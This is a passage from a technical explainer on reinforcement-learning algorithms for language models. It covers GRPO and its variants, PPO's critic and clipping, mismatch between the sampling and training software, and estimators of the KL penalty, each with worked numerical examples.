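Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, also compares responses to the same prompt. It computes a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, which includes the response's own reward, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO combines this advantage with PPO's clipping rule, but the advantage can also be used in plain REINFORCE. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), that keeps the subtraction and drops the division.

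If one of four responses is correct, the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0) and their mean is 0.25. RLOO compares each response with the average reward of the other three, which is 0 for the correct response and 1/3 for each wrong one. Dr. GRPO uses a baseline of 0.25 for all four responses. GRPO subtracts the same baseline, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

| | Correct response | Each wrong response |
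|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +1 | −0.333 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.577 |

Software that divides by k − 1 when computing the standard deviation gets 0.5 instead of 0.433, so GRPO's advantages become +1.5 and −0.5.

The RLOO advantages are 4/3 times those of Dr. GRPO. The same holds for any rewards, with 4/3 replaced by k/(k−1). If S is the sum of the group's rewards,

r_i − (S − r_i)/(k−1) = (k r_i − S)/(k−1) = (k/(k−1)) × (r_i − S/k)

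Including a response's own reward in its baseline therefore multiplies the expected gradient by (k−1)/k. If k is the same for every prompt, a larger step size compensates, so the advantages in RLOO and Dr. GRPO are equivalent up to this constant factor.

### The effect of dividing by the standard deviation

For this single group, GRPO's advantages are also a multiple of the others. But dividing by the standard deviation causes a problem when it differs between prompts. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is √(p(1−p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and small near 0 and 1. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

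With very large groups, GRPO multiplies the gradient of each prompt's success rate p by 1/√(p(1−p)). That factor is 2 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.05 and 10 at p = 0.01. GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, which is steepest near p = 0 and p = 1, instead of the average of p. Small groups limit the effect. With k = 8, the most uneven group that still has mixed rewards contains one response whose reward differs from the other seven, and its scaling factor is only 1.5 times that of an evenly split group.

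Researchers disagree about whether this bias is harmful. Lambert points out that the policy may have the most to learn from a prompt with one correct response among many failures, and that removing the division gives such prompts less weight. This argument doesn't justify giving almost-solved prompts the same boost.

Hu and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed rewards, GRPO's advantage is biased at any group size, because each response's own reward also enters the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. An unusually good response raises that standard deviation and so reduces its own advantage. They also criticise RLOO, but RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so this part of the proof does not apply to it.

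They also warn about groups whose rewards are nearly equal. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of (0.501, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the same advantages as (1, 0, 0, 0), so a meaningless difference between two reward-model scores moves the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Right-or-wrong rewards avoid this because their smallest possible difference is a whole point. Their claim that the advantage explodes is not strictly correct, since with the first definition of the standard deviation no advantage in a group of k can exceed √(k−1), or 1.73 for k = 4.

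### Scaling over the whole batch

REINFORCE++ computes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over the whole batch instead of each prompt's group. Dividing by the same standard deviation for every prompt changes the step size but not the balance between prompts, and with a thousand or more responses, a single reward hardly affects that standard deviation. The method works with one response per prompt (k = 1), so every response in the batch can come from a different prompt.

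Subtracting the batch mean has the same weakness as the moving average, since it ignores how hard each prompt is. Hu and colleagues therefore offer a second version for reasoning and tool use that first subtracts the group mean and then divides by the batch's standard deviation. The difference shows up in a batch of two prompts, one with rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) and one with rewards (1, 1, 0, 0):

| | Prompt 1: right, wrong | Prompt 2: right, wrong |
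|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75, −0.25 | +0.50, −0.50 |
| GRPO | +1.73, −0.58 | +1.00, −1.00 |
| REINFORCE++ | +1.29, −0.77 | +1.29, −0.77 |
| REINFORCE++ with group mean | +1.60, −0.53 | +1.07, −1.07 |

Plain REINFORCE++ gives no extra credit for a rare success on the harder prompt. The version that uses the group mean multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by the same number.

Hu and colleagues tested the plain version on general chat, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a learned reward model. With one response per prompt, it scored 46.7 on the Arena-Hard benchmark. GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6, both with four responses per prompt, and ReMax scored 45.1. On competition mathematics, with several responses per prompt, batch-wide scaling beat GRPO by about two points on one test from outside the training distribution and by one point on another, but lost by one point on a test resembling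 the training data. On tool use, the version with the group mean averaged 24.1% over five benchmarks, against 22.6% for GRPO.

The largest difference came from training on only 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems but solved almost none of the following year's, even with 16 attempts at each. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training problems and solved 40% of the new ones within 16 attempts. However, few developers would train on only 30 problems, and all these comparisons come from the team that designed REINFORCE++. The larger experiments show differences of one or two points, which is weak evidence for preferring one form of scaling to another.

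### Groups with equal rewards

If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO give them all an advantage of zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. (GRPO software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) With k = 8 responses per prompt, this happens to 66% of groups when the policy's success rate on a prompt is 5% or 95%, but to only 0.8% when it is 50%. Many of the sampled responses can therefore be wasted on problems that are too hard or too easy for the current policy.

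A program can discard these groups and draw other prompts until the batch is full. Under RLOO, the discarded groups would have contributed zero to the gradient, so replacing them changes the scale of the average gradient but not its direction. Larger groups also help, but sampling them takes more compute per prompt.

The batch mean avoids this problem, but the signal it gives instead is of little use. Adding a third prompt with four wrong answers to the two-prompt batch above would give all four answers negative advantages. If the policy can never solve that prompt, the true gradient of its expected reward is zero, so lowering the probability of those answers only adds noise. Hu and colleagues report that such uninformative responses can destabilise training on tool use, and they recommend subtracting the group mean in that setting.

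### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO also averages over tokens within each response before it averages over responses. The policy gradient uses the sum over tokens, so dividing by the length |y| changes what the training maximises. For a fixed baseline b and freshly sampled responses,

E[((r(x,y) − b)/|y|) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] = ∇E[(r(x,y) − b)/|y|]

The right-hand side is the gradient of a different objective, which favors shorter responses when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong. With b = 0.25, a correct response contributes +0.0075 at 100 tokens but only +0.00075 at 1,000, while a wrong response contributes −0.0025 at 100 tokens and −0.00025 at 1,000.

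Liu and colleagues identified this bias and found the same division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's published objective does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every training text fills a context of the same length, so dividing by that length is harmless.

Some, but not all, of the growth in response length during GRPO training comes from the formula itself. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with GRPO, responses grew steadily longer, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Responses grew longer with both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled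 off, they kept growing under GRPO, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their length and made wrong answers much shorter at similar accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Some findings obtained with GRPO hold without its length bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only correct responses, where the bias should favour shorter outputs, with training on only wrong ones, where it should favour longer outputs. Repeating the experiments without the bias gave the same performance trends.

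Two remedies are common. Dr. GRPO divides every response's sum by the same constant, such as the maximum permitted length. DAPO, another GRPO variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the batch. Lambert compares the methods on a four-token response and a seven-token response with equal advantages. Averaging within each response gives each token a gradient of 0.25 in the short response and 0.14 in the long one, while both remedies give all eleven tokens the same gradient. He warns that processing a batch in several pieces and adding up their gradients can change the balance again, so the division has to be checked in the code as well as in the formula.

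### Current practice

In March 2026, Carrino and colleagues described GRPO, which compares responses within a group, as the de facto standard for training models to reason. In Lambert's comparison of algorithms, two newer methods for very large models, GSPO and CISPO, keep GRPO's group-relative advantage but change how training handles responses from a slightly older policy.

Researchers agree less about the scaling. Hu and colleagues cite three later projects that favour the batch's standard deviation over the group's. They say the largest, ScaleRL, which ran experiments of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, found batch-wide scaling only "slightly superior". Lambert presents division by the group's standard deviation as a trade-off rather than a mistake. For a run with right-or-wrong rewards, the group mean with no division, or with one divisor for the whole batch, is easier to justify because it keeps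 the objective derived in the previous section. A run that can sample only one response per prompt has to replace the group mean with the batch mean or ReMax's greedy response.

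## Running PPO: the critic, clipping and reused samples

REINFORCE gives every token of a response the same advantage and discards its samples after one update. PPO adds a critic, a second network whose predictions give each token its own advantage, and a clipping rule that lets the program take several gradient steps on the same responses. One round of training goes like this:

1. Sample a batch of responses from the current policy and store the log-probability of every token. This version of the policy is now the old policy, π_old.
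2. Score each finished response with the reward model or the automatic check.
3. Place the score on the last token and give every other token a reward of zero. (Runs with a drift penalty usually also subtract a small charge at each token.)
4. Run the critic over the responses. For each token it outputs a value V_t, a prediction of the reward still to come, based only on the prompt and the earlier tokens.
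5. Compute each token's advantage from the rewards and the values.
6. Split the batch into minibatches and take several gradient steps on the policy and the critic. The advantages and the stored log-probabilities stay fixed during these steps.
7. Make the updated policy the new π_old, discard the responses and sample again.

Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch is common, though DAPO takes 16. The developers of the open model Tülu 3 used four update iterations per batch for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, but only one for the 405-billion version, to keep it stable. The training loop uses four networks: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) blame sparse rewards and inefficient exploration for PPO's sensitivity to its settings when training on text.

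### How the critic sets each token's advantage

The calculation starts from the change in the critic's prediction when the policy writes a token. If r_t is the reward on token t, the prediction error is

δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

with V set to zero after the last token. A positive δ_t means that the response now looks more promising than it did one token earlier. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested on simulated walking robots, adds up the errors from token t onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each token:

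A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

The full formula also contains a discount factor, which is set to 1 here. A program computes A_t backwards from the last token, using A_t = δ_t + λ A_{t+1}.

Take a correct response of three tokens, with rewards (0, 0, 1) and critic values (0.5, 0.6, 0.8):

| Token | Reward | Value | δ | Advantage at λ = 1 | at λ = 0.95 | at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
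| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At λ = 1 the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token, such as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the first token. This is REINFORCE with a separate baseline for each token. At λ = 0 the advantage is the change in the prediction from one token to the next. Values of λ in between average the estimates computed one token ahead, two tokens ahead and so on.

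Lowering λ makes the advantage estimates less noisy but more biased. Suppose a solution begins well and ends with a careless slip. With λ = 1, as in REINFORCE, the wrong answer lowers the advantage of the good opening too. With a lower λ, the opening's advantage depends mostly on the critic's prediction shortly afterwards, before the slip, so the slip has less effect on it.

But this helps only if the critic is right. Suppose its third value is a mistaken 0.3 instead of 0.8. At λ = 0, the second token's advantage becomes 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the update makes a good token less likely. At λ = 1, that advantage stays at 0.4. The error then changes only the third token's advantage, where it acts as a poor baseline and adds noise but no bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem, because a biased estimate may lead to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

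Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models. This setting suits short responses better than long ones. In a token's advantage estimate, an error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95^100, or 0.6%, and one 1,000 tokens later has a weight of about 5 × 10^−23. In a long chain of reasoning, the final score therefore affects the early tokens' advantage estimates almost entirely through the critic's intermediate predictions.

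### Training the critic, and how it fails

The critic learns by regression. Its target for each token is the advantage plus the value recorded when the batch was sampled, and its loss is the squared difference between its current output and that target. In the example, the targets at λ = 1 are (1, 1, 1), which is the reward at every token. At λ = 0 they are (0.6, 0.8, 1), so each value moves towards the next one, and the effect of the outcome spreads back only one token per round.

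Some programs limit how far the critic's estimate can move from its recorded value in one round, as PPO does with the policy. If the policy and critic share layers, the program has to combine their losses with a coefficient, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* also allows a bonus that rewards varied output. Separate networks avoid conflict between the two losses but use more memory.

At the start of training, the critic's estimates for partial responses are unreliable. If developers start the critic from the reward model, its output halfway through a sentence may mean very little, because the reward model was trained to score finished text. If they start from the policy, they have to add an untrained output layer. According to Lambert, research has not established best practices for turning a language model into a value function.

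If the untrained critic outputs the same number c everywhere, every δ_t is zero except the last, which is r − c. The advantage of a token n tokens before the end is then 0.95^n × (r − c). In a 1,000-token response, the final 60 tokens receive 95% of the total weight, so the policy learns almost nothing about how to write the earlier part. An untrained critic whose values vary randomly from token to token does more harm, because that variation enters the advantages.

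*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces PPO's collapse on long chains of reasoning to the training of the critic. The arithmetic above suggests two precautions: train the critic alone on the starting policy's responses before the first policy update, and use a λ of 1, or very close to it, when responses are long. A useful check is the share of variance the critic explains,

1 − variance(G_t − V_t) / variance(G_t)

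where G_t is the reward that actually arrived from token t onwards. A result of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the critic does no better than a constant. A negative value means that its errors vary more than the rewards themselves, so at λ = 1 a constant baseline would probably give less noisy updates.

### Correcting for reused samples

After the first gradient step the policy has changed, so the batch no longer comes from it. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it:

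ρ_t = π_θ(y_t|x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) / π_old(y_t|x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The ratio ρ_t weights each token, so a token that the current policy is twice as likely to write as the old policy counts twice. Maximising the average of ρ_t A_t over samples from the old policy gives the gradient E[ρ_t A_t ∇log π_θ(y_t|…)]. On the first step every ratio is 1, so this is the ordinary policy gradient.

The correction is only approximate. An exact one would also account for how likely the current policy is to produce the earlier tokens, which means multiplying the ratios along the response. The product can be very large or very small even when every ratio is close to 1. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and if each has a ratio of 0.99, it is about 0.00004. PPO instead uses each token's ratio alone, and the resulting error is small only while the two policies are close.

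The ratio does not need Z(x) either, because the softmax has already normalised both language models token by token, so the program can read their probabilities directly. A ratio of the target distribution π*(y|x) to the old policy would need Z(x), because π*(y|x) contains 1/Z(x). The critic also works without Z(x), because it learns only from the rewards of sampled responses.

### The clipped objective

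Nothing in the average of ρ_t A_t discourages very large changes. With a positive advantage, the program can raise the average by increasing the ratio without limit. PPO therefore maximises

E[min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)]

where clip replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Ratio | Advantage | ρA | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient? |
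|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Yes |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes |

In the first two rows, the policy has already moved the token's probability far enough in the desired direction, so the minimum is a constant and its gradient is zero. In the last two rows, the probability has moved in the wrong direction, perhaps because of updates on other tokens. The gradient there is nonzero, so training can still reverse the change.

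Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but it doesn't hold the policy inside the interval. The three-response example from the earlier sections shows this, with each response treated as a single token. The responses A, B and C had advantages of −0.7, +0.3 and +1.3. One full gradient step changed their probabilities from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.375, 0.349, 0.276), so their ratios are 0.75, 1.16 and 1.38. On a second step with the same batch, clipping silences A and C and leaves only B:

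| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second gradient without clipping | −0.34 | +0.03 | +0.30 |
| Second gradient with clipping | −0.04 | +0.07 | −0.03 |

The clipped gradient is much smaller, as intended. It also points in a different direction, and following it slightly lowers the probability of C, the best response, because raising B's probability takes some from the others. A fresh batch would correct this. A run that takes many steps on each batch makes more of its updates with such distorted gradients.

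*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, against 0.76 at ε = 0.1 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. Penalizing the KL divergence between the old and new policies scored at most 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. The policies were tiny networks that started from random parameters, so these scores are weak evidence about the best ε for a pretrained language model.

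If the program takes only one gradient step per batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Lambert notes that developers often run PPO and GRPO this way. Both methods then reduce to a policy gradient, with a critic in PPO and a group baseline in GRPO.

### Trust regions and rare tokens

PPO's clipping is a substitute for a trust region, a limit on how far an update may take the policy from the one that produced the samples. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), maximised the average of ρ_t A_t under an explicit cap on the KL divergence between the two policies. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that clipping approximates that constraint without TRPO's computationally intensive second-order calculations.

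Clipping is an uneven approximation because it restrains rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit of 1.2 when its probability rises to 0.012, a negligible change in the model's behaviour. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, since its ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Rare tokens include the unusual reasoning steps that a run may most need to reinforce. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 to give such tokens more room.

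DPPO, a 2026 method, measures the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. According to a comparison of methods in Lambert's textbook, it does not clip ratios, but drops a token's gradient when the token's probability has moved by more than 0.2. It therefore keeps the gradient when a probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05, a ratio of 5, but drops it when a probability falls from 0.9 to 0.65, a ratio of 0.72.

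### Reading the clipped fraction

Most PPO software reports a clipped fraction, but its definition varies. Lambert describes it as the share of samples whose ratio lies outside the clipping interval, which includes some that still have a gradient. The code in his textbook counts only tokens whose clipped term is smaller than the unclipped one, which are exactly the tokens with no gradient.

A clipped fraction that rises over the steps within one batch is normal, because the policy is moving away from its samples. If it rises from batch to batch, each round is changing the policy more than before and wasting more of the data. The obvious remedies are a lower learning rate or fewer steps per batch. On the first step of each batch, the fraction should be exactly zero if the training software has computed both probabilities. Anything above zero means that the samples came from a different version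 of the policy, or that the sampling and training software compute different probabilities.

The reward curve is a poor way to detect these problems. Zheng and colleagues found three measurements more informative about stability than the reward or the loss: the policy's perplexity (how uncertain it is about each next token), its response length and its KL divergence from the starting model.

### Stale samples and mismatched software

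Reasoning models may write from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer. If the system waits for the slowest response, most of the hardware sits idle. Developers therefore sample on one group of processors, train on another, and run both continuously. This makes the responses stale, because the policy has been updated by the time they reach the trainer. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that different parts of a single response may even come from different versions of the policy. Staleness is worst when models work as agents, because some episodes end in minutes and others take hours or days.

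Identical parameters do not guarantee identical probabilities. Sampling and training usually run on separate programs, each tuned for its own job, which may use different number formats or low-level routines. Because computers round, the order of addition can also change the result. Marek and Ryabinin give the example of a four-bit format in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Special routines that always add in the same order fix this, but they use the hardware less efficiently. Using the 16-bit format fp16 in both programs reduces the difference in probabilities but does not eliminate it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* that fp16 covers a narrower range of values, so large gradients may overflow.

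Such small errors might seem likely to average out. Marek and Ryabinin argue that they don't, because part of the error pushes in the same direction at every step. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, both with probability 0.5 in the trainer, but the sampler writes the first one 60% of the time. Every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the first token's logit is +0.5 when the sampler writes that token and −0.5 when it writes the other, so the average update is

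0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1

The trainer moves towards the sampler. The system then copies the new parameters to the sampler, which adds its bias again, and the next round moves the trainer in the same direction.

For a general reward R, with s for the gradient of a token's log-probability in the trainer, they split the average update after a given beginning of a response into two parts:

E[R s] = E[R] E[s] + Cov(R, s)

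All averages here are over the sampler's output. The covariance of R and s is the learning signal. The product E[R] E[s], called drift, is zero when the sampler and trainer agree, because E[s] is then zero. Subtracting a group mean reduces drift but does not remove it, because the advantage averages to zero over the whole group but is positive on average after a promising opening and negative after a mistake.

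Marek and Ryabinin note that a baseline equal to the expected reward at each point in the response would cancel drift. A PPO critic approximates that baseline, so an accurate critic reduces noise and also protects against mismatch, though that protection is lost if the critic is badly trained.

### Truncated importance weights

The most widely used repair treats the software gap as another importance-sampling problem. For each token, the program computes

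w_t = min(π_train(y_t|…) / π_sample(y_t|…), C)

where both probabilities use the same parameters, and multiplies the token's loss by w_t. The cap C, often 2, keeps a rare token with an enormous ratio from dominating the update. Lambert lists six open-source training libraries that have adopted truncated importance sampling, as researchers call it.

With several gradient steps per batch, PPO needs this weight and its own ratio:

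E[min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t) × w_t]

Here w_t corrects for the difference between the sampler's and the trainer's software, and ρ_t covers only the changes in the parameters since sampling. The program therefore has to keep three probabilities for each token. Suppose the sampler gave a token probability 0.20, the trainer gave it 0.25 with the same parameters, and after some training the trainer gives it 0.275. Then w_t is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, and ρ_t is 0.275/0.25 = 1.1, which is inside the clipping interval.

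Some software skips the middle figure, 0.25, and divides 0.275 by 0.20. The ratio is then 1.375, so PPO clips a token with a positive advantage even though training has raised its probability by only 10%. PPO would have clipped the token even on the first step, when the ratio was already 1.25. This is often why the clipped fraction is nonzero on the first step.

### Ratios for whole responses, and weights that keep every gradient

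GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) and CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization) change PPO's ratio. Both come from developers of very large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Token ratios in these models are especially erratic. A few extreme ratios can dominate an update, or clipping can remove the gradient from scattered tokens, so that only parts of a response contribute to the update.

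GSPO computes one ratio for the entire response y, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

ρ(y) = (π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x))^(1/|y|)

It then applies PPO's minimum and clipping to ρ(y), with one group-relative advantage per response. Token ratios of 1.3 and 0.77 nearly cancel in the mean, so ρ(y) varies far less than the individual token ratios. The clipping interval must therefore be narrow, and Lambert gives 0.9997 to 1.0004 as the original default. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the upper limit allows the total probability to rise by 49%, since 1.0004^1000 is 1.49. For 10,000 tokens, it allows the probability to rise by a factor of 55.

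GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response because the reward also applies to the whole response. Because of the root, however, ρ(y) is not a true importance weight. When GSPO clips a response, it drops all of its tokens. Differentiating ρ(y) also produces a factor of 1/|y|, the same division by length that biases GRPO. In their comparison of methods, Marek and Ryabinin removed this factor by summing the token gradients instead.

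CISPO keeps a ratio for each token but clips it as a weight and leaves the gradient alone. Its objective averages

sg(clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)) × A_t × log π_θ(y_t|…)

where sg, for stop-gradient, tells the software to treat the weight as a fixed number. The gradient is the clipped ratio times the advantage times ∇log π_θ, which is REINFORCE with a bounded weight on each token. The factors multiplying ∇log π_θ differ as follows, with ε = 0.2 for PPO and limits of 0 and 2 for CISPO:

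| Ratio | Advantage | No clipping | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 5 | +1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | −5 | −2 |

A rare but valuable token whose ratio has jumped to 5 gets no gradient from PPO and a weight of 2 from CISPO. The last row shows that PPO does not limit how large the ratio can get when the advantage is negative. The open-source library verl adds a second clip at a ratio of 3 for this case. CISPO limits each token's weight but keeps pushing the token's probability in the same direction however far it has already moved, so it relies on a moderate learning rate and few steps per batch.

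Lambert thinks both methods are most useful for very large models, and notes that academics running smaller experiments have studied them less and benefited less from them. For a dense model of a few billion parameters that trains on fresh samples, PPO's original ratio may be good enough.

### Removing drift directly

Capping an importance weight lets some drift back in, because the cap applies to exactly the tokens on which sampler and trainer disagree most. Marek and Ryabinin propose score centering, which subtracts the average of s under the sampler from each token's s. In the two-token example, this subtracts 0.1 from the gradient on the first logit, and the average update becomes zero. The loss for one token is

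−A (log π_train(y_t|…) − Σ_v π_sample(v|…) log π_train(v|…))

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the program treats the sampler's probabilities as constants. Storing all of these probabilities for every token would take too much space, so the sampler records them only for its 128 most likely tokens, and the trainer fills in the rest with its own rescaled probabilities. Recording only 32 worked as well in the settings tested.

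In their largest experiment, Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics while storing the sampler's parameters at progressively lower precision. With a mild reduction, plain policy gradient stayed stable for 800 steps and did as well as the corrected versions. As precision fell, training became less stable and score centering began to outperform truncated importance weights. With stale samples, combining the two worked better than importance weights alone. Marek and Ryabinin designed the method they were testing, and they say they struggled to find natural conditions in which the best methods differed significantly within a few GPU-hours. Lambert reports that many leading laboratories already use score centering, but he doesn't name any.

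Liu, Liu and colleagues instead train the policy to reduce the mismatch, by subtracting from each token's advantage the absolute difference between the token's probabilities in the two programs. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model this prevented collapse, but it slowed early learning and lowered the final score. Penalising only differences above a threshold worked better, as long as the threshold was not too high. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as an optimisation problem and proposes a learning-rate schedule to fix it.

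Each of these corrections adds bias, needs more storage or introduces extra settings, and the mild case in Marek and Ryabinin's experiment required none of them. Logging the difference between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities from the first batch onward takes little compute and shows whether a run has a problem worth correcting.

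## Limiting drift from the starting model

PPO's clipping limits how much one round of updates can change the policy, but thousands of small rounds can still move it far from the starting model. The KL penalty penalizes this total drift. It takes only a few lines of code, but training libraries implement it differently, and some versions don't enforce the penalty that the objective specifies.

### Inside the reward or beside it

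Classic PPO charges for drift at every token. It subtracts β u_t from the reward on token t, where

u_t = log(π_θ(y_t|…) / π_ref(y_t|…))

RLOO subtracts β times the sum of the u_t from the response's score. GRPO leaves the reward unchanged and adds a second term to the loss, an estimate of the divergence at each token, which the software differentiates directly. Lambert names where the penalty is applied and PPO-style clipping as the main practical differences between GRPO and RLOO.

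Whether the penalty goes inside the reward or in a separate loss term matters, as does the choice of estimate. When PPO clips a token, a penalty inside the reward contributes no gradient for that token, but a separate loss term still pulls the policy back toward the starting model. A penalty inside the reward also lowers the reward more for long responses. If the policy drifts by 0.01 per token and β = 0.05, a 100-token response loses 0.05 points and a 1,000-token response loses 0.5.

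GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but doesn't divide the penalty, so the penalty's coefficient relative to the original reward is β times that standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt with a 50% success rate and 0.1 on one with a 1% success rate, so the penalty is five times weaker on the harder prompt.

### Three estimates of the divergence

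The exact divergence is another sum over all responses, so programs estimate it from samples. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, compared three estimates in a blog post that programmers have copied widely. With u for the log-ratio of policy to reference model,

k1 = u

k2 = u²/2

k3 = e^(−u) − 1 + u

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, but single values are noisy and often negative. k3 adds π_ref/π_θ − 1 to k1. This addition averages to zero because weighting π_ref/π_θ by π_θ and summing gives the total of π_ref, which is 1. So the average of k3 is also the KL divergence, and k3 is never negative. The average of k2 is slightly wrong, but it is close to the KL divergence when the two models are similar.

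The three-response example shows why k3 is appealing. One gradient step moved the probabilities of A, B and C from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.375, 0.349, 0.276), so the true divergence is now 0.034.

| | Average | Standard deviation of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.034 | 0.26 |
| k2 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| k3 | 0.034 | 0.017 |

k1 would need more than 200 times as many samples to match the precision of k3. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that k3 can be badly biased, or have infinite variance, when the two distributions differ in their tails. Suppose the policy has almost stopped writing half of what the reference model writes, and has kept the relative probabilities of the other half. Every response it samples is then twice as likely as under the reference model, so u = 0.693 each time, which is the correct divergence, but k3 gives 0.5 − 1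 + 0.693 = 0.193. The average of k3 would be right only if the sample included the abandoned responses, which almost never turn up. If only k3 is logged, a loss of variety can therefore look smaller than it is, even when the estimates show no noise.

### What each estimate does as a loss

A program that puts one of these formulas in the loss treats the sampled responses as given and differentiates the formula. Only log π_θ depends on the parameters, so

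∇k1 = ∇log π_θ(y|x)

∇k2 = u ∇log π_θ(y|x)

∇k3 = (1 − e^(−u)) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

The gradient of k1 does not depend on the reference model, and its average over the policy's own responses is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient without penalizing drift, whatever the value of β.

The average of the second is the gradient of the objective's penalty, KL(π_θ‖π_ref). Liu and colleagues prove that, on fresh samples, k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward have the same expected gradient.

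In the third, the 1 averages to zero. The rest, written as a sum, is

−Σ_y π_θ(y|x) × (π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)) × ∇log π_θ(y|x) = −Σ_y π_ref(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ)

The policy's probability cancels and the reference model's takes its place, which gives the gradient of the divergence with its arguments swapped. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that published pseudocode and open-source libraries contained this mistake. The derivative of an accurate estimate can be inaccurate, because changing the parameters also changes which responses appear in the sample, and differentiating the formula ignores that effect.

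They add a telling variation. The estimate u + λ(e^(−u) − 1) has the correct average for any number λ, but differentiating it gives λ times the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π_θ). With λ = 0 there is no penalty, and with λ = 10 there is one ten times as strong, though every version estimates the same divergence. Tang and Munos conclude that the restraint k3 provides is incidental, and they call the implementation a bug. (Anyone who reads these papers side by side should check the formulas, because Tang and Munos use "reverse KL" for KL(π_ref‖π_θ), while Liu and colleagues use it for KL(π_θ‖π_ref).)

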